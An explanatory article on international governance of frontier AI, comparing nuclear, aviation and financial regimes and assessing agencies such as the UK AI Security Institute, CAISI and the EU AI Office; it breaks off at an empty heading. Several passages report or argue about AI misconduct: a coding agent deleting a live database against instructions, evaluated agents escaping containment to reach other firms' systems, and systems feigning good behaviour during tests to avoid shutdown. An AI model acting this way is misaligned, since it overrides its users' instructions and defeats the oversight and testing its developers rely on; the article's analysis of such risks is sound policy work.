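# International cooperation on frontier AI risk: governance capacity and the precedents from nuclear, aviation and financial regulation

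## What the debate is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. A few companies build these systems, hundreds of millions of people use them, and governments have been discussing since 2023 how to manage the risks together. The risks depend on both the technology and the institutions around it. A more capable system can cause more harm, but it also matters whether anyone outside the company knows what the system can do, and whether anyone has the authority and staff to act on that knowledge. If institutions matter in this way, there is reason to study the regimes that already exist for nuclear material, aircraft and banks. A regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which states jointly manage one problem.

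### Frontier AI, capability and governance capacity

Frontier AI has no settled definition. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 used the term for highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) gives both this definition and a narrower one, which covers only models that could severely threaten public safety. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation with contributors from many countries, uses a wider definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). This definition includes leading specialised models, as well as robots and other systems built on top of models, and sets no fixed threshold of size or training compute (the computing power used to make a model).

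The systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 are a clear example of frontier AI under the Seoul wording, but only for that period. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A rule that names particular models therefore becomes outdated unless somebody keeps revising it.

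Model capability is what an AI system can do with given tools and computing power. In one competition, for example, an AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The figure comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The definition includes tools and computing power because the same model can do more in some settings than in others. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) describes three ways to gain capability without improving the underlying model: using more computing power for each answer, adding software that helps the model carry out tasks, and giving it restricted assets. A safety test before release measures one configuration, and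 a customer may later run a stronger one.

Governance capacity is the ability of public and private institutions to learn what developers are doing, set rules for it, enforce them and respond when something goes wrong. For example, if a company discovers that one of its agents has damaged a customer's computers, but no rule requires it to tell anyone and no office exists to receive the report, other companies with the same flaw learn nothing. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries on evidence up to the end of August 2026 and found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only six, compared with sixteen for writing and updating standards. The assessment relies on public information, so it would miss any reporting channel that a government keeps confidential, and the organization warns against reading it as a ranking.

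### The harms, and how they cross borders

The debate is mainly about three kinds of harm. The first is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to hurt others, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The second is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the third, errors, breakdowns or attacks spread through hospitals, banks, power grids or public offices that rely on AI.

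The evidence for these harms is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The report, which uses evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Dependence on AI has caused smaller accidents that show how such harm can happen. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database even though the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform's response included separating customers' working databases from those used for development.

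*A Frugal AI Framework for India* reports that some critics dismiss the term "frontier AI" as hype that draws attention away from harms people already suffer and toward hypothetical doomsday scenarios. This objection is fair when an argument rests on loss of control alone, but much weaker when the concern is fraud, hacking and failing infrastructure. The World Internet Conference finds that risks in these areas have already, to a considerable extent, become real harms.

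All of these harms can begin in one country and affect people in another. The most common route is ordinary commerce, in which a company runs its model in its own data centres and customers abroad use it over the internet. By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. A regulator in a customer's country may have no power over the company and no way to see its tests. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it, because products, accidents and misuse all arrive from other countries.

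Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, copy it and run it on private machines. Publication has benefits, especially for researchers and companies with few resources. But nobody can recall the weights, users can remove the protections more easily, and the model may run where no one monitors it. A government can ban further distribution at home, but the ban does not affect copies abroad.

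Agents add a more direct route, since an agent with internet access in one country can send commands to a computer in another. Conventional hacking gives some idea of how often attacks cross borders. The European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 attacks between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322 struck several member states, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). That is only about 3%, but it leaves out attacks launched from abroad against victims in only one country.

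### Five international bodies

Proposals for managing AI internationally borrow heavily from older organisations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, finds that nuclear models are especially prominent in proposals on safety standards, monitoring or verification (checking that another party is keeping an agreement). Aviation and financial regulation are other common precedents.

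- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards for civil aviation and examines how well each state oversees its own airlines and airports.
- The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions, by the count in KNF's *International organizations*, a page of the Polish financial supervisor, to write common standards for supervising banks.
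- The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009, looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinates the national authorities and standard-setters that deal with them.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and FATF counts over 200 jurisdictions that have committed to them.

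### What an international body can do

Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, asked what an international body for AI might do. They listed eight functions in two groups. The first group, on research, development and diffusion, covers safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The second, "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", covers setting safety standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. Enforcement appears in that heading but is not listed as a separate function. It should be, because a body can monitor a state well and still have no means of changing what the state does.

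Building scientific agreement requires a body of research, experts who know the current technology, and some distance between those experts and the governments that appoint them. Climate science had more of all three than AI does. Ho and colleagues note that there is relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write one assessment for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also argue that broad representation gives a panel legitimacy but may leave it unable to agree on anything useful when the subject is this uncertain and controversial. The *International AI Safety Report* is one attempt at a compromise. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers, but an independent writing team has the final word, and the text makes no specific policy recommendations.

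Standards need to be set quickly, but international bodies seldom move fast. Ho and colleagues suggest that a standard-setter could work with faster expert groups, or that the states with frontier developers could begin alone when a risk is urgent. A small group of states decides more quickly, but it may then find it harder to enlist the countries it left out. People already use AI for many harmless purposes, so somebody also has to decide which systems pose enough risk to justify international rules, and revisit that decision as the technology changes.

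A standard has little effect in a country with no one to apply it, so helping states meet standards takes money, technical advice and a national authority that can use both. This function is less disputed than the others, perhaps because it threatens nobody. Ho and colleagues also expect financial and technical support to persuade some states to join.

Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. States can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. FATF and ICAO examine whether a country has adopted the right regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Inspection is more intrusive, and some people have asked whether AI will require international inspectors in large data centres, roughly like those of the IAEA. All monitoring needs information that the monitored party does not fully control, and the more intrusive forms need access that a state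 has to grant. States worry that inspectors will pass secrets to their rivals, so a workable scheme must also protect those secrets.

International oversight also needs something outsiders can observe. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and find traces of fissile material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent, and that an AI agency which copied the IAEA without accounting for this would lack the IAEA's source of knowledge. Ho and colleagues are more hopeful, because advanced AI development relies on large amounts of compute, which may make big projects easier to track. Both points can be right, because a count of chips shows how much computing someone could do, but only indirectly what the resulting model can do. Financial monitoring has a similar weakness when applied to AI. It works through banks, but *Hardware-Level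 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an organisation running its own machines does not go through such an intermediary.

How much monitoring an international body needs to do depends on the problem it is meant to solve. Ho and colleagues, who map institutional functions to goals, give monitoring no role where states merely want compatible regulations, a possible role in making development safe, and a definite role where geopolitical rivalry is itself the source of risk. Much of the disagreement over an "IAEA for AI" is about which of these situations the world is in. Standards and advice may be a large part of what governments need if they already want safe AI and lack only know-how, but if each fears that caution will let a rival take the lead, they will want proof of what the rival is doing.

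Enforcement requires someone able and willing to penalise violations. Maas and Villalobos, in a 2023 survey that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises, treat the enforcement of standards or restrictions as one of seven institutional models for AI, with the IAEA among the most frequent examples. However, the IAEA cannot compel a sovereign state to do anything. It relies on other states to apply pressure, and cases of non-compliance show how hard that becomes when the major powers disagree. Ho and colleagues consider trade conditions instead. States could refuse AI products from countries that fail to meet international standards, much as they can close their airspace to airlines from countries with inadequate aviation oversight. They could also reserve access to advanced models or computing resources for participants. The functions from the research group, together with control over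 inputs, would then give an organisation leverage, because it could withhold the benefits it offers.

### Binding and non-binding agreements

States can choose whether to make their commitments to each other legally binding. A state that consents to a treaty has a legal duty to the other parties to carry it out, and breaking it violates international law. Declarations and guidelines are usually non-binding, so a government that ignores them may damage its reputation, lose business or lose its partners' goodwill without breaking international law.

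Whether an international agreement is legally binding does not determine whether it is effective. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its parties, but attempts to negotiate a verification system have failed, so there is no agreed way of checking who complies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, by contrast, was set up by a charter that is not a treaty. Under that charter, it has no supranational authority, its decisions lack legal force, and it depends on its members' commitments. National authorities in both member and non-member countries nonetheless write its standards into domestic law, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, so banks there must obey rules that no state was obliged to adopt. Many states outside FATF's full membership also follow its standards because, according to Ho and colleagues, they see doing so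 as in their own interest.

There are already both binding and voluntary international agreements on AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, while the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in 2023, is voluntary.

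## How institutions change the risk from a given model

The same AI model will probably do less harm in a country with well-defended hospitals, police who understand computer crime and a regulator who hears about accidents than in a country without them. Few people dispute this, just as few dispute that accident rates differ between countries that fly similar aircraft. Writers disagree about how much protection institutions can provide. Some conclude that much of the work on AI safety should move from the models to the institutions around them. Others reply that any institution will fail once the systems are capable enough.

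### Danger relative to what states can prevent

The argument does not depend on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with an invented history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's version, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would leak and the materials would still be everywhere. The explosion is equally powerful in both histories, but they differ in how many people can cause one and whether any state can stop them.

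Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, or cooperate with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have varied motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

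Different technologies require different institutions to manage their risks. A bomb that is easy to make calls for policing inside each country. Policing does little about a weapon that rewards whichever government strikes first, because the danger comes from governments. Severe climate change would need agreement between states as well as enforcement at home, since billions of people would each gain a little from doing slight damage. Bostrom also describes a technology with a hidden flaw, which better cooperation would not guard against because even well-coordinated governments would adopt it, believing it was safe.

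Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his nuclear example, treaties helped limit the spread of weapons, but so did the difficulty of making the material for them. When he wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group had ever had one.

The remedy Bostrom imagines for the worst cases is also extreme. Everyone would wear a device around their neck that records video and sound for computers to analyse. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, and he deliberately leaves most objections to such surveillance aside. A reader can accept that risk depends on institutions and still reject this kind of surveillance.

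### Why a test of the model does not settle its safety

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied a similar idea to language models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about a deadline at work. The harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model that wrote the email doesn't have access to. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write legitimate ones.

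They find the same problem in biology, where most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers put a model's output to use. These defences are email filters and lists of malicious websites for phishing, and controls on materials and equipment for biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. Some material, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. They also see an advantage in keeping a model on the developer's servers, because staff can review hundreds of requests from one account and judge intent far better than a model can from a single request.

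A reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections make sense inside the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful. This is the better formulation, and Narayanan and Kapoor come close to it when they say that work on models is not useless. Their examples depend on what models can do at the time. In 2024, they judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws, but that judgement needs to be revisited whenever models improve.

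Capability also changes after a developer has finished a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, whose three sources of added capability appeared earlier, give examples of each:

- Extra computing power for each answer allowed a small model from the Qwen family to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
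- Added software turned a language model into Big Sleep, a Google system with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- Restricted assets, such as secret data on software flaws or pathogens, could add a great deal, but a developer who does not hold them cannot measure how much. In one line of research, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

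Regulators therefore need to look beyond the finished model. The company that builds software around a model can test the combined system, a cloud provider can notice unusual use of computing power, and an agency with secret data can decide whether to connect a model to that data. But Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring by cloud providers raises privacy, legal and commercial problems that nobody has investigated in depth.

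Gains from extra computing power and from the software built around a model also make control harder. Once people know how to build useful software around a model, the method spreads freely, and extra computing power helps weaker open-weight models catch up with proprietary ones. Critics answer that the underlying model still limits what the system can do, and they can point out that Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as weaker models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems stay with a few companies. That seems right for ordinary crime, but the critics have a point about the most extreme capabilities, where controlling frontier models keeps much of its value.

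### Adapting to capabilities that already exist

Societies can also reduce the harm from a capability without changing what it is or who has it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation. It describes a chain from a system's development through its spread and use to an initial harm and then the wider impact. Most proposals for advanced AI act on development or spread, while adaptation acts on the later steps through avoidance, defence and remedy.

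In one example, a criminal uses AI to write targeted phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make this harder by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). Training and email warnings reduce the chance that a message succeeds (defence). If the criminal still gets in and sells the files to a foreign state, false documents planted among them make the theft less useful (remedy).

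One argument for adaptation is that AI capabilities become cheaper to develop. The compute to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. As a capability gets cheaper, governments have to watch more developers, including smaller ones, until restricting them is neither practical nor desirable. Bernardi and colleagues identify where institutions can act, but they make no claim about how well any of their suggested measures would work, so evidence of that has to come from elsewhere.

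Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They argue that loss of control requires capable systems to gain power and then use it against people. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, mostly addresses how a powerful system would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power, using tools such as audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, automatic shut-offs and actions that people can reverse.

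"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will adopt many safety controls out of self-interest, and that regulators will step in where the market fails. Its best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious about safety and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. The comparison covers only four companies, but the causal link between Cruise's approach and its decline is fairly direct.

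Social media platforms, by contrast, competed to make their recommendation systems more aggressive, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace harm to a product. After a car crash, it is clear which car was involved. Much of the harm from AI may be harder to trace, especially when the developer, the customer and the victim are in different countries.

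*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the same institute, argues for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, restrictions delay access by only months, and governments should use that time to protect schools, hospitals and power grids. The essay also admits that such work needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. This is a serious weakness in its position, because resilience is a good alternative to restriction only where somebody has the capacity to build it.

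There are economic reasons to expect too little preparation for AI failures. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), observes that everyone shares the benefits of being ready, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. Developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and contain little about who would do what if it failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies state in advance what they will do, and with what resources, if a particular event occurs. The registry could reveal that two organisations are each relying on the other to act.

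### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation helps to show where the two sides differ. It is illustrative only, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Suppose that:

yearly harm = dangerous events × share that get past controls × damage per event

A dangerous event is any attempted attack or malfunction that could hurt someone. If there are 1,000 such events a year, controls miss 10% of them, and each missed event does an average of $1 million in damage, the yearly harm is $100 million. If better controls miss only 1%, harm falls to $10 million. The number of events multiplied by the average damage would then have to grow tenfold for harm to return to $100 million. That takes about 3.3 doublings, so how long the better controls keep harm below $100 million depends on how fast that product doubles.

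| Share that gets past controls | Doublings offset | Time bought if the other factors double yearly | Time bought if they double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 1 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Falls from 10% to 1% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | about 13 months |
| Falls from 10% to 0.1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | about 27 months |

This calculation gives some support to people who stress institutions. Better controls cut the harm from the same model, used the same way, to a tenth, and three years is a useful delay. It also supports their critics, because a single improvement only delays the harm. If the other factors double every year, institutions must halve the share that gets through every year to keep harm constant, reducing it from 10% to about 0.01% over ten years. If the other factors double every four months, controls must become eight times better each year. Few if any regulators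 seem to have kept up such a pace for long.

The formula simplifies the real relationship, because institutions and capability can each affect all three factors. Institutions can reduce the number of events through avoidance, the share that succeed through defence, and the damage through remedy. A more capable system may get past controls that stopped its predecessor. If controls that miss only 1% of events failed completely, harm would rise a hundredfold.

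Averages are also misleading when one event could be catastrophic. Suppose 100 independent attempts are made each year. If each has a 10% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Cutting the chance to 1% still leaves a 63% probability of at least one success. To reduce that probability to about 1%, controls would have to stop all but one attempt in 10,000. Bostrom similarly suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few such people it would take.

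### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic separately reported that systems it was evaluating had reached other organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026), an article in the digital identity trade publication Biometric Update, describes both cases and concludes that the risk from an autonomous system depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model.

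Capability was part of the cause. Much software has internet access it should not have and never breaks into anything. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, which the chatbots of 2023 probably could not have done. According to Biometric Update, the UN's scientific panel on AI called the case "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how humans could lose control of AI.

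Configuration mattered just as much as capability. In Anthropic's case, a properly closed network would have kept the models away from outside systems, whatever they were capable of. In OpenAI's case, the barrier around the test did not hold. The break-in required both a capable model and an opening in the test environment, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them by percentage.

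If a barrier fails and an agent leaves its test environment, monitoring helps staff notice, cut the agent's connection and warn the organisation whose systems it has reached. Until they cut the connection, the agent's credentials and tools limit how much it can do there.

These events are a problem for part of the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give a system consequential work only after it has behaved well in less critical settings, so that dangerous systems fail early, before they can do much harm. Here the harm to outsiders came from the early setting itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that tests need to be better isolated, but two of the world's leading AI developers failed to isolate theirs well enough. Anyone who assumes that controls will be nearly perfect should explain why the next company will do better.

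### When a system is more capable than its overseers

Better isolation and monitoring reduce risk only if people can build controls that usually work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this can't be assumed for systems far more capable than humans. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals directly, and nobody has a reliable method for producing the intended goals. A capable system with different goals would have a reason to behave well during tests, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it or shut it down, so passing the tests would show very little. A system that could plan better than the people guarding it would need to find only one weakness in the audits, permissions and shut-offs around it, and people might not get a second chance if it did.

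If this is right, the illustrative calculation is useless for such a system, because the share that gets past controls is close to 100% however well the institutions work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises this objection against Narayanan and Kapoor. It disputes six of their theses, including the claims that control without alignment is enough and that policymakers can set aside a category of "speculative risk".

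Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the premise. They do not expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and they treat deception as an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine a system's internals and place several barriers around it, though they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. The argument depends on the premise, and nobody can settle whether it is true by studying today's systems alone.

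They use the term "speculative risk" for a risk whose true level may be zero, and compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system might behave differently when observed, and in that case more testing would not resolve the uncertainty in the same way.

More capable AI could also weaken institutions even if no system escaped human control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry that AI will concentrate power, reduce social trust, damage the free press and contribute to democratic decline. They add that a company deploying AI could become so powerful that its failure would do enormous damage before it suffered in the market. A weakened government would have more trouble carrying out the resilience policies the two recommend.

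The reply to the containment argument is that institutions still decide whether and when anyone builds such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of this, since they call for an international ban. Governments can restrict access to a model. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone for 18 days. But the directive applied to one company within one government's reach, so it is weak evidence about whether rival states could agree not to train a system at all.

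Bostrom gives an example of how such a decision can go wrong. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Suppose they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and needed ten more years to be sure. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait but feared that Germany would not. They might have gone ahead, although everyone would have been safer if all sides had waited. The outcome would have depended on an institutional decision, and no institution in 1945 could have made waiting safe.

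Preventing construction has drawbacks too. In their essay on extraordinary intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that enforcement would have to extend to open-weight models and might end in government control over what researchers can publish. The policies also conflict, so a government cannot expect more governance to reduce every risk. Making powerful models widely available could help defenders stop hackers and prevent a few companies from dominating the market, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

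The weak claim, that governance matters as well as capability, still holds. The strong claim, that governance matters more, is hard even to state. When factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the harm, so none outweighs the others. Governance can matter more only in the sense that, over a given period, people can improve controls by more than advances in AI increase the other factors. This is plausible for phishing, where defenders have had decades to improve their filters and most victims can recover. It is less certain for attacks on badly defended hospitals and small public agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be at real risk during the transition. If nobody could contain a system, controls added after it was built would have almost no effect, and the strong claim could be true only of the decision whether to build it.

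## What governance capacity consists of, and how much exists

Better controls require people to design them, test them and make companies use them. Most of the public bodies that might do this for frontier AI are only a few years old, and what they lack varies. The United Kingdom has a strong team of specialists, but they cannot give a developer orders. The United States has shown that it can make a company switch off a model, but not that it can do so precisely.

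### Five parts of capacity

In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He warned against measuring it by results, because results depend on much else. Losses from AI-assisted fraud, for example, could fall because officials did their jobs well or because banks changed their software. He preferred to look at an agency's capacity (its resources and the skill of its staff) and its autonomy (its freedom from detailed political instructions).

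*The Problem-Solving Capacity of the Modern State* (2014), edited by Martin Lodge and Kai Wegrich, divides capacity by the jobs a government has to do: analysing problems, regulating, delivering services and coordinating organisations that must act together. For AI, these two approaches suggest five parts of governance capacity, each of which an outsider can measure at least roughly.

- Information is what officials know about AI systems and accidents. Useful measures are the number of models they test before release, how much access they get, and how many serious incidents companies report to them.
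- Expertise is the ability to make sense of that information. It shows in the number of technical staff, how long they stay, and how their pay compares with the industry's.
- Legal power is what an authority can compel a company to do. Anyone can read this in the statutes, which set out rights to demand documents, inspect, give orders and impose fines.
- The means of carrying out a decision are the money, tools and cooperation between agencies that turn an order into a change in behaviour. Past cases are the best evidence, especially how long an order took to work and how many people it affected by mistake.
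- Independence from the regulated firms depends on who pays the agency, where its staff come from and go to, and whether it publishes findings that companies dislike.

Independence in this list means independence from companies, whereas Fukuyama's autonomy means autonomy from politicians, and an agency can have one without the other. Adding the five parts into a single score would be misleading, because an agency with brilliant staff but no access to models could score well and still be unable to do much.

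### Staff, money and access

The UK's AI Security Institute has the best record of testing. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute describes itself as a research organisation and has no regulatory powers. A developer could withdraw from its agreement without breaking the law, though it would lose goodwill.

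The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most writing still uses the older name. CAISI examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and its advice is not binding.

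CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year $10 million loan. It reports that the British institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. Both articles' funding figures imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

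CAISI's funding was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would double it, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the government to attract them for limited "tours of duty".

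CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, days after his appointment, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Transformer notes that documents accompanying recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. That comparison is suggestive but would not include anything CAISI told the companies in confidence.

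The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many work on research and industrial policy. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) says the EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing its AI Act, but gives no source, so the figure is a poor basis for comparison.

The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments and registration for many generative AI services before the public can use them, and political content is a large part of what it checks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, links existing research institutions and represents them abroad. Neither body appears to publish staff or budget figures for its work on frontier AI, so their expertise is hard to judge from outside.

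Developers and their suppliers spend far more. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate from December 2025 that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investments in 2026. That is about $60 million an hour, or CAISI's annual appropriation every ten minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the money goes to buildings and chips, and a regulator does not need to spend as much as the industry it regulates.

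The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a mature safety regulator, had a budget of about $940 million and roughly 2,800 staff in the mid-2020s. Even Obernolte's $100 million would give CAISI only about a tenth of that budget. Fees on the companies it regulates cover most of the commission's costs, so its income is steadier than that of a small office that relies on yearly appropriations. The commission also oversees radioactive waste and the use of radioactive material in hospitals and elsewhere, so its size does not show how many people AI regulation would need.

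| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Access | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80–90 million | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements | None of its own |
| US CAISI | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Voluntary agreements | None |
| EU AI Office | No reliable figure | More than 125 in 2025 | Legal right since August 2026 | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines or withdrawal |
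| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million | Roughly 2,800 | Inspection | Can license plants, give orders and shut them down |

### What the law allows

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that agencies mostly relied on companies' own reports or voluntary access, and could not compel full disclosure. This is still true of the British and American institutes, but less true of the European Union since August, when the Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

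The underlying duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. For models already on the market by August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Most large developers have agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties.

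Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The powers cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU, which matters because few frontier developers are European. After only a few months of enforcement, it is too early to judge how well the AI Office can use these powers.

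California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large AI developers to disclose information. They must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size. The law does not require a licence, so the state cannot stop a developer by refusing one.

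New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the state will gain more information about frontier AI than direct control over it.

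President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal process in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and help it choose trusted partners for early access. Companies may still face pressure to take part. When a member of Congress asked how the government would get the next company to cooperate, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, replied that companies now knew the government had "tools" at its disposal. S&P Global (2026) reported the exchange in July, a few weeks after the bureau used those tools on Anthropic.

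### The order to stop foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

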